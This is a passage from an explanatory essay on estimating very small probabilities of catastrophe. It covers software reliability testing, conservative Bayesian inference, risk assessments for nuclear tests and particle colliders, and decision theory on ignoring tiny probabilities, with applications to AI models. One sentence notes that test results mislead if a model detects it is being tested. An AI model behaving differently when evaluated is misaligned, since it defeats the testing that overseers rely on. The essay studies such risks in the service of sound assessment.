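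Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, written by students, and concluded only that a multi-version system may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that multiple versions are useless. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that the critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding.

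Much better programs might still fail independently, but Butler and Finelli explain that nobody could show this by experiment. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions are independent, two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure is a thousand times higher, testers could still run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failures, and take that as evidence of independence.

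Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models now write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. Writing N versions used to cost roughly N times as much as writing one. The lower cost does not make the versions more independent. Versions written by the same model, or by models trained on much the same text, seem at least as likely to share misconceptions as versions written by students at two universities.

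### Assuming the worst that the expert allows

If strong claims depend on priors, reviewers need a way to guard against overoptimistic ones. Experts can seldom describe their beliefs in full. An engineer may be 95% sure that a system's failure probability is at most one in 10,000, but have no idea how to distribute the remaining 5% over higher failure probabilities. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) helped to found what became known as conservative Bayesian inference. This method uses only the beliefs the expert has stated and makes the least favourable assumptions consistent with them.

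Before any testing, the least favourable prior puts 95% of the belief on a failure probability of exactly one in 10,000 and the other 5% on certain failure. The chance that the next use fails is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

If an engineer is 95% sure that the failure rate is one in 10,000, a cautious reader therefore has grounds to accept only a rate of about one in 20. The engineer's 5% doubt contributes about 500 times as much to that figure as the failure rate she claimed.

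Suppose the system passes 1,000 tests. This rules out certain failure, so the doubtful 5% must be assigned to a lower failure probability. The worst case is a probability of about one in 900, which is high enough to raise the overall chance of failure but low enough for the system to have had a fair chance of passing every test. After the tests, the chance that the next use fails is at most about one in 8,400.

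A thousand tests have improved the figure enormously by removing most of the doubt about the engineer's claim. But however many more tests the system passes, a reader who assumes the worst will never get a figure below one in 10,000, because the engineer never said the system might be better than that.

### A chance of perfection

An expert can remove this floor by assigning some probability to the system having no relevant fault at all. This can be reasonable for software. Unlike a bolt, which wears out and so never has a failure rate of zero, a program fails only if it contains a fault that some input will trigger, and a short program may well contain none.

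Littlewood and Strigini think that good engineering practice is evidence that a program is free of faults. Careful specification, review and proof aim to prevent or find every fault. These methods do not directly support a particular failure rate such as 10^-9, but they may justify, say, 90% confidence that the program has no faults.

Such a belief changes what an observer can conclude from a clean record. The table compares the earlier ignorant observer with one who was 90% sure at the outset that there was no fault, and who assumes the worst about the remaining 10%.

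| Length of the next run | Chance of no failure, no prior opinion | Chance of no failure, 90% sure of perfection |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the clean run so far | 50% | at least 97% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | at least 93% |
| 1,000 times as long | 0.1% | at least 90% |

In the last column, the chance never drops below 90%, however long the system runs, because a system without faults doesn't accumulate risk. This approach treats "this failure is impossible" as a claim that someone holds with a stated degree of confidence. But a 10% doubt is far too large for a catastrophe. To meet a limit of one in ten million by this route alone, someone would have to be 99.99999% sure that there is no fault, and it is hard to imagine what could justify that confidence.

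Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a more promising use for the idea in systems with two unlike parts. Suppose a complicated main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and a simple backup has a one in 1,000 chance of containing any relevant fault. Both can fail on the same demand only if the main system fails and the backup is faulty. Whether the backup is faulty was settled before the demand arrived, so a difficult input cannot make it more likely. The chance that both fail on a given demand is therefore at most one in ten million:

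1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

This multiplication avoids the problem that Knight and Leveson found, because only one of the two numbers is a failure rate. But both numbers must be right. If one misunderstanding made the engineers too optimistic about both the main system and the backup, the product will be too small. And if the backup does have a fault, the fault is present on every demand, so the chance that the protection fails at some point in the system's life may be no lower than one in 1,000.

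Hardly anyone would expect a large AI model to be free of faults. A short program that prevents the model from operating a particular machine is much more likely to be, which is a reason to keep such safeguards small enough to check completely.

### What a proof rules out

Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what the program must do. Such a proof covers every input the specification allows, including those no tester would have tried. It should therefore give a developer the strongest case for leaving a software failure out of the analysis.

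Littlewood and Strigini raise two difficulties with proof. A proof may contain a mistake, whether a person or a program produced it, though they expected better tools to reduce this problem. The more persistent difficulty is that a proof is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. For example, even if a controller is proved never to open a valve while the recorded pressure is too high, the valve may still open at the wrong moment if the pressure sensor sticks or the specification sets the wrong limit.

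Bridge builders allow for such mismatches by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it usually has no single quantity, like load, for which engineers can leave a margin.

A developer can at least make the dependence on assumptions explicit. If A stands for all the assumptions of the proof, and a reviewer cautiously supposes that the system will fail whenever one of them is false, then

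probability of failure ≤ 1 − P(A).

A developer who is 99.9% sure of a proof's assumptions can claim a failure probability no lower than one in 1,000, even if the proof is flawless. That may be good enough for a backup in the Littlewood and Rushby scheme, but it does not justify leaving a catastrophe out of the analysis.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. By 2011 they reported better tools and more experience, but were disappointed that nobody was collecting the statistic that would matter most here, how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

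For AI models, the specification is probably the harder part. Engineers can define precisely what it means for a program to refuse every command that isn't on a list. Nobody has a comparable definition of "does not help to cause a catastrophe" that covers everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do.

### Learning from use

Products in wide use can build up operating records that no laboratory could match. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes out of service per year until a large outage in January 1990. But such a record exists only once people already depend on the product.

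In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, applied the 3/n calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

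Commercial fleets have since provided far more data. In July 2025 Waymo announced that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. Even if nobody had died during those miles, the upper confidence bound would have been 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate. The same miles give a much more precise estimate of the injury rate, because injuries are far more common than deaths. They are weaker evidence about the current cars than about the fleet's past, because Waymo keeps changing the software.

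A popular AI model accumulates uses much faster than cars accumulate miles, but heavier traffic does not lower the bound on catastrophes per year. Suppose a model handles a billion requests in its first year without a catastrophe. The bound on the probability of catastrophe per request is then 3 in a billion. If the model handles another billion requests the following year, the bound on the expected number of catastrophes in that year is 3. The yearly bound is the same whether the model has a thousand users or a hundred million, because extra traffic lowers the bound per request but increases the number of requests per year by the same factor. At constant traffic, it would take 30 million years without a catastrophe to show that the rate is below one in ten million per year.

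### Where the tests come from

Research on testing AI systems has kept the statistics and focused on how to choose test cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), a technical report from a German software company, considers systems such as obstacle detectors for driverless trains. Programmers can't fix a single wrong answer in a neural network the way they would fix a fault in ordinary code, so Wiesbrock argues that only the proportion of wrong answers can show how good the system is.

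He gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit both the chance of rejecting a good system and the chance of accepting a bad one. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is one in a million, the system's true rate is half that, and each error may occur 5% of the time. The formula then gives about 32 million tests, roughly ten times the 3 million needed under the 3/n rule. The 3/n rule allows no failures, so this system would pass only 22% of the time even though its failure rate is acceptable.

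These numbers are valid only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. In Wiesbrock's example, a program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy, while another reverses the proportions and measures 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions he gives for Germany, the program's accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers worked correctly, but testing more pictures chosen in the same way would only have made each more confident in the wrong figure.

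An average failure rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that may miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million, so its average roughly meets the limit even though its miss rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Testers would have to establish the limit for each group separately, with billions of tests per group.

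The 3/n bound can be adjusted if the test cases are unrepresentative in a known way. If no kind of request is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the bound on the failure rate in use is k × 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, the bound rises from 3 in a million to 3 in 1,000 if the largest such ratio is 1,000. If a kind of request occurs in use but never in the tests, there is no finite k, and the tests place no limit on how often the system fails on it.

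Every result here, from Butler and Finelli's test times to conservative Bayesian inference, depends on the assumption that the tests are a fair sample of use. Littlewood and Strigini stated this assumption in 1993 and thought it realistic for some industrial software, whose operators know roughly what inputs to expect. The developers of a general-purpose AI model know much less about what people will ask of it. The tests are also not a fair sample if users hunt for failures or if the model detects that it is being tested. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, describes quantitative risk assessment for AI systems as an important open area of research.

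## 1942 to 2010: experiments that might have destroyed the Earth

At least twice in the twentieth century, physicists had to judge experiments whose worst possible outcome would have killed everyone. They could not test for that outcome and then fix its cause, as testers of other systems can when they see a failure, so they argued from theory and from what had already happened in nature.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

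In 1942, physicists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss whether they could build a hydrogen bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that they also wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a far bigger one that engulfed the world. Robert Oppenheimer passed the question to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist in the American bomb project, who took it seriously.

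Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. Fusion would spread through the air if each newly heated region gained more energy from it than it lost, mainly as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared these gains and losses in a 1946 report, the year after the first bombs exploded. Where they did not know a quantity, such as how readily nitrogen nuclei react, they assumed a value that made the spread of fusion more likely. The losses still always exceeded the gains, according to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The margin shrank at extreme temperatures, which only bombs much larger than those then planned could have produced.

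The three physicists did not claim complete certainty. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way. They also wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They gave no probability of catastrophe and no result from which to calculate one.

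### Three in a million

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine interview with Compton. According to Kent, Compton said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

Later accounts disagree about the figure and what it meant. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than three in a million, and presents it as the odds Compton calculated. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* presents three in a million as the condition Compton set for going ahead. If it was a condition, it was a tolerability threshold, and Compton was willing to accept a small risk to the whole world to avoid losing the war. With a little over two billion people alive at the time, a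 three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

It is also doubtful that anybody calculated the risk. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the bomb project's theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, so the analysis did not support any statement about probabilities. He thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably did give the number, since he never corrected Buck's article, even though it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future.

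Bethe told Horgan that before the first test it had never occurred to him that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. But soon after the war, Time quoted him as telling a Senate committee only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". He may have been more cautious because he was speaking to politicians.

Even if Bethe was right that the air cannot burn, a probability of ignition could still make sense as a degree of belief, because the physicists might have made a mistake in their calculations. Some researchers have since proposed that AI companies calculate a figure like Compton's.

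### Strangelets and the Moon

The next such dispute was over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which was to smash gold nuclei together at record energies. In 1999, newspapers reported the idea that it might destroy the Earth. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of these disputes, the laboratory's director asked four physicists for a report. One of them was Frank Wilczek, whose letter to a magazine had helped start the alarm.

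The four paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would collect electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb nuclei, and might grow until it had consumed the planet. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, explains that this could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps of it lasted long enough, those lumps were negatively charged, and the collider could make them. The four considered each condition unlikely.

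The Moon's survival was also evidence that RHIC was safe. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking it for about five billion years, and some of these collisions resemble those in a collider. Iron nuclei alone have hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times with at least the energy of an earlier Brookhaven machine. If such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have been destroyed. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 gold collisions in its planned ten years.

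Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this comparison. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably break up before it came to rest. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

Dar and colleagues therefore looked at the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. From this, they obtained an upper bound on the risk equivalent to two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

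This argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues note that a strangelet might last long enough to start growing at RHIC but decay in space long before a star formed around it. The stars would then be unharmed even if the collider were dangerous.

The table below gives the bounds for ten years of running and the expected number of deaths if the risk equalled the bound, assuming a population of six billion.

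| Evidence | Assumption | Bound on catastrophe | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon | Iron collisions at lower energy are a fair comparison | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 |
| The Moon | Only collisions involving gold-like nuclei count, but lower energies will do | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |
| The Moon | Only collisions at RHIC's energy count, but iron will do | 10^-5 | 60,000 |
| The Moon | Only gold-like nuclei at RHIC's energy count | None | No useful limit |
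| Stars | The Earth's destruction would be fast | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 |
| Stars | The destruction would take up to a billion years | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 |

The first four rows all rely on the Moon's survival. They range from a bound of two in a hundred billion to no bound at all because the physicists change their assumptions about how nature makes strangelets. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously and considered the assumptions behind the worst case bizarre, but the Moon's survival cannot confirm that judgement about physics.

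Evidence from stars also gave less assurance of safety as colliders grew. For heavy-ion collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was building near Geneva, Dar and colleagues found a safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, which implies a bound on the risk of roughly one in 10,000 per year. They suggested improving the limits or relying more on theory.

### Sixty thousand expected deaths

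The first version of the Brookhaven report contained weaker bounds based on the Moon's survival. Its authors described two of them, about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that no sane person would reassure the public with a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The authors then refined their calculations, which tightened the bounds tenfold, and withdrew the reassuring phrases. They added that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

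Kent thought the new bounds were still too weak to justify the experiment by themselves. He multiplied each one by the number of people at risk:

10^-5 × 6,000,000,000 = 60,000 expected deaths.

Multiplying the main bound from the stars, a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone, by a world population of 6 billion gives 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that if society is averse to risk, and counts N deaths as at least N times as bad as one, then that chance is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He doubted that the American government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd".

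The multiplication is sound, but it gives an upper limit on the expected deaths, because each bound is the largest risk that the evidence leaves open. Kent says that if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero. His test is whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk equaled the bound. If we would not, the bound alone is not enough reassurance.

Even as upper limits, the numbers are low. Kent explains that they come from setting the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon at one. The Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving even then, so its survival is only weak evidence against so high a number. At the usual 95% confidence, the bound would be three times as high, just as the bound on a failure probability is 3/n after n tests without a failure. The bound of 10^-5 would become 3 × 10^-5, and the expected deaths would become 180,000.

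Kent suspects that the Brookhaven authors overlooked this. On their first calculation, a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC would imply about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which it could not have survived. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain catastrophe, but not a one in 10,000 chance of one. That chance would imply only one strangelet, which the Moon may well have escaped.

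To find a stricter limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below one in a million per year, even if the accident would probably kill only about five people. For an accident that would kill six billion people, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 10^-15 per year. If the lives of future generations count equally, and humanity might last as long as the Earth, the limit falls to 10^-22.

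Some people at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid impact. An impact large enough to wipe out humanity has very roughly a one in a billion chance of happening each year, so on this view a smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent was not persuaded, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that these deaths were few compared with those of everyone now alive, who will all die within about 120 years anyway.

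Kent partly concedes a better objection to his limits, which is that new physics from the experiment might lead to discoveries that save many lives. The chance of that need not be small compared with 10^-15. But someone who argues this way is no longer claiming that the risk is negligible and must show that it is worth taking. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone planned the experiment, so that scientists with a stake in it would not have to choose one afterwards.

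Jaffe and colleagues replied, in effect, that the bounds had never been central to their argument. They believed that well-established physics ruled out a dangerous strangelet, and that no limit could be set if critics were free to assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent accepted that this argument might be defensible, but complained that the public had heard a different one.

### Why our survival is weak evidence

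Another fear at Brookhaven was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. A violent enough collision could then start a bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that cosmic rays have already produced about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10^11 collisions by that number gives a bound of 2 × 10^-36 on the probability that RHIC would start such a bubble.

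Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected to this kind of reasoning. Anyone who looks back at their planet's history will find that it has not been destroyed, however dangerous the universe is. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face the same hazard. If it destroys a tenth of them, 900 remain, and if it destroys nine tenths, 100 remain. In both cases, all the survivors find that their own planet has never been destroyed, so they cannot tell from that alone how dangerous the hazard was.

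One can avoid this bias by looking at objects whose destruction we would probably have survived to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom point to the other planets of the solar system, planets that pass in front of distant stars, and stars more than ten billion years old, all of which have survived cosmic rays. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence if its conversion would have released enough energy to kill everyone on Earth.

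Vacuum decay needs a different approach, because we could not see another star's destruction before the bubble reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. They used estimates of when habitable planets form to calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years at any given place.

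They then used the Brookhaven report's estimate that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. They calculated that the risk from an accelerator was below 10^-12 per year, which they called "reassuringly small".

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that the Earth's age is generally no evidence about such risks. Catastrophes such as asteroid impacts can destroy a planet only after it has formed. If they strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to reach any given age as one that formed early. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which credits Kent with finding loopholes, applies the argument only to vacuum decay, where it seems much stronger because no habitable planet could form in a region whose vacuum had already decayed.

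Kent's second criticism is harder to answer. Under the Brookhaven report's most cautious assumptions, nature exceeds the accelerator by a factor of only ten, so the bound would be 10^-10 per year instead of 10^-12. Nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was nearly as small as 10^-12.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument about its probability is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X *if* its argument is sound. The total probability is

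P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose that a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. Then

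P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6.

The risk is about 1,000 times higher than the report states, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken. Lowering the calculated risk further would therefore hardly help. Even if the report concluded that the catastrophe was impossible, the reader's estimate of the risk would still be one in a million.

The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the second term would barely change it. Doubt about an argument tends to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate is already so close to zero that it can hardly fall.

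Ord and colleagues estimated how often arguments are flawed from the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model gave an estimate of between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regarded the retraction rate as a lower bound, because many errors are never found or are not serious enough for a retraction.

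They also considered arithmetic mistakes. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they know lives depend on the doses. Risk analysts are probably more careful, but Ord and colleagues thought one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations was a reasonable guess. The analysis by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times Dar and colleagues' yearly bound of two in a billion.

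These rates apply only roughly to a collider report, because biomedical papers differ from particle physics papers and a report on the end of the world attracts more critics than an ordinary article. A mistake may also leave the conclusion intact. Tegmark and Bostrom published their objection about survival after RHIC had been running for five years, and their corrected analysis still found a very small risk. Anyone who counts every mistake as a flaw should therefore assume a lower risk of catastrophe when a flaw is present.

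Ord and colleagues separate three ways in which an argument can go wrong:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- The theory may be right but the model may leave something out. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had neglected reactions of one kind of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
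- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

The Castle Bravo test gives some reason to question Bethe's certainty that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the air. The same laboratory, Los Alamos, underestimated the bomb's yield, although its physicists understood the underlying theory and had every reason to get the answer right.

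### A guess inside the formula

The formula's weak point is that P(X | not A), the risk if the argument is flawed, is hard to estimate. Finding a mistake in a calculation does not show how dangerous the experiment is. The table varies this number and keeps the others from the example.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
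| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 0 | about 1 in a billion |

The guess therefore determines most of the answer. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use, and that their own numbers are illustrations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to such complaints in general by arguing that probabilities in risk management are often rough and disputed, but people still have to choose, since doing nothing is one of the options.

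That reply justifies guessing, but it does not make any particular guess reliable. The formula is more useful for working out what someone would have to believe to accept a risk. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Many physicists would think it far lower, but they would have to say why. For an AI safety case with a limit of one in ten million on the probability of catastrophe, and a one in 1,000 chance of a flawed argument, the risk given a flaw must be below one in 10,000.

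Some reasons come from what was known before anyone made the argument. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so Ord and colleagues think that refusing to drop it is just as likely to do so. Igniting the air is different because nitrogen releases energy when it fuses, and only the balance between energy gained and energy lost prevents a fire. A strangelet would need several unlikely properties at once to be dangerous, and a mistake about supernovae would not make any of them more likely.

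Ord and colleagues also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should accept a report's figure of 10^-9, the 10% chance that they are right raises the overall probability of disaster to about 10^-7, a hundred times the report's figure.

### Several arguments at once

A second argument can reduce the error term if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose each argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent. The chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe when the arguments fail is one in 1,000, the error term falls from 10^-6 with one argument to 10^-9 with two.

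Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, for using this approach. It contains three arguments:

1. Several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate almost at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived them.
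3. If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

The third argument does not depend on our survival, since we would still be here even if a distant white dwarf had collapsed. If the theories behind the first two arguments are wrong, only the third matters.

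Showing that arguments fail independently is as hard as it was for Knight and Leveson's programs. If a flaw in the first argument means a 10% chance of a flaw in the second, the probability that both fail is one in 10,000, and the error term in the example rises from 10^-9 to 10^-7. Kent warned that the theoretical case for RHIC and the bounds from the Moon and stars were not independent, because the bounds also rested on theory. If several good arguments fail together, the world may also be stranger and more dangerous than if only one fails.

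People who want an argument to succeed may overlook the same flaw in all its parts. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, therefore recommended assigning one group of scientists to attack the safety case. Ord and colleagues suggest the same. They also suggest that others independently repeat the calculations and check the model's predictions about smaller, more common accidents.

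Giddings and Mangano gave no probability in their study, concluding only that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In a talk, however, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Suppose, very generously, that each of three arguments had only a one in a million chance of being flawed, and that the flaws were independent. The probability that all three were flawed would be 10^-18, so the risk of catastrophe if they were would still have to be below 10^-22 for the total to be below 10^-40.

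## 2000 to 2026: should a rational agent ignore tiny probabilities?

Kent judged the collider by multiplying a tiny probability of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. Standard decision theory recommends the same method for every choice. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an online introduction to the problem, compares two charities. One is certain to save one life, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second will probably save nobody, but the theory recommends it because it saves ten people on average.

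Many people will accept multiplying an outcome's value by its probability when the probability is 1%. This seems much less sensible at one in a billion billion, and some philosophers think that we should ignore a probability once it is small enough.

### Bernoulli's game

In 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli, Jacob's nephew, described what is now called the St Petersburg game. In the modern version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected, or average, winnings (1/2 × $2, then 1/4 × $4, and so on), so the total is infinite. A player who maximises expected winnings would pay any price to play, although half of all games pay only $2.

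Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (quoted in Kosonen, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, 2022). Bradley Monton revived the idea in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He proposes setting very small probabilities to zero, however much is at stake, and then maximising expected utility as usual. One of his reasons is that people live only once, so a policy that has good results on average may never benefit them.

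The table shows what the game is worth if the player ignores every game length whose probability is below the threshold. The forum post *People neglect small probability events* quotes a survey that gives Bernoulli's own limit as five tosses.

| Whose threshold | Probability | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1 in 32 | $5 |
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | $17 |
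| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | $50 |

These thresholds differ enormously, but they all imply a modest price for the game, so a player hardly needs to choose between them. The choice matters a great deal for a catastrophe, because Buffon would ignore a one in a million chance of disaster and Monton would count it.

Monton thinks each person may choose their own threshold. Kosonen finds this reasonable for someone's own preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which risks are better or worse for everybody.

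### Believing zero and acting as if zero

Someone can follow Monton's rule and still believe that a failure has a probability of one in ten million, which lets them respond to new evidence. Suppose a warning sign appears that is 1,000 times as likely if the failure is coming as if it is not. The probability rises to about one in 10,000, which is above a threshold of one in a million, so the failure returns to the analysis. Because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability, no evidence could change the mind of someone who really believed that the probability was zero.

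Acting as if the probability were zero still has odd effects. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who exclude a possibility will not take any bet on it. A company that excluded a catastrophic AI failure would refuse to pay one cent for insurance that would pay a billion dollars if it occurred. At a probability of one in ten million, the expected payout of that insurance is $100.

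### What a threshold is meant to prevent

Without a threshold, one very improbable possibility can determine every decision. In a story known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal is almost sure the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise even a one in a quadrillion chance of being true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and he should pay. If he gives it a smaller chance, the stranger can promise more. In the same way, anyone could demand any precaution by describing a large enough disaster.

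The research organisation Rethink Priorities argues in *An epistemic defense of rounding down* that there are sometimes good reasons to round very low probabilities down to zero. One reason may be that such estimates can easily be wrong, as Ord and colleagues argued, and if the stakes are large enough, the error alone determines the answer.

However, an agent who refuses to follow tiny probabilities must sometimes turn down a trade that seems well worth making. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces their probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth making. But after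 50,000 trades, the chance that her ticket works is less than one in 10^21, and she dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of ranking such gambles has one of three unwelcome features. A reckless ranking favors giving up a certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a bigger one. A timid ranking at some point favors turning down an arbitrarily large gain because its probability is slightly lower. The third kind ranks each ticket above the one before it but does not rank the last ticket above the first.

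A threshold of one in a million makes the woman timid. If she values each year equally, she accepts 13,808 trades and refuses the next, though it is just as good a bargain. By then she has exchanged a certain year of life for a one in a million chance of a longer one, so she will almost certainly die that night. The threshold stops her from taking the most extreme gambles but doesn't make her choices look sensible.

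### The de minimis principle

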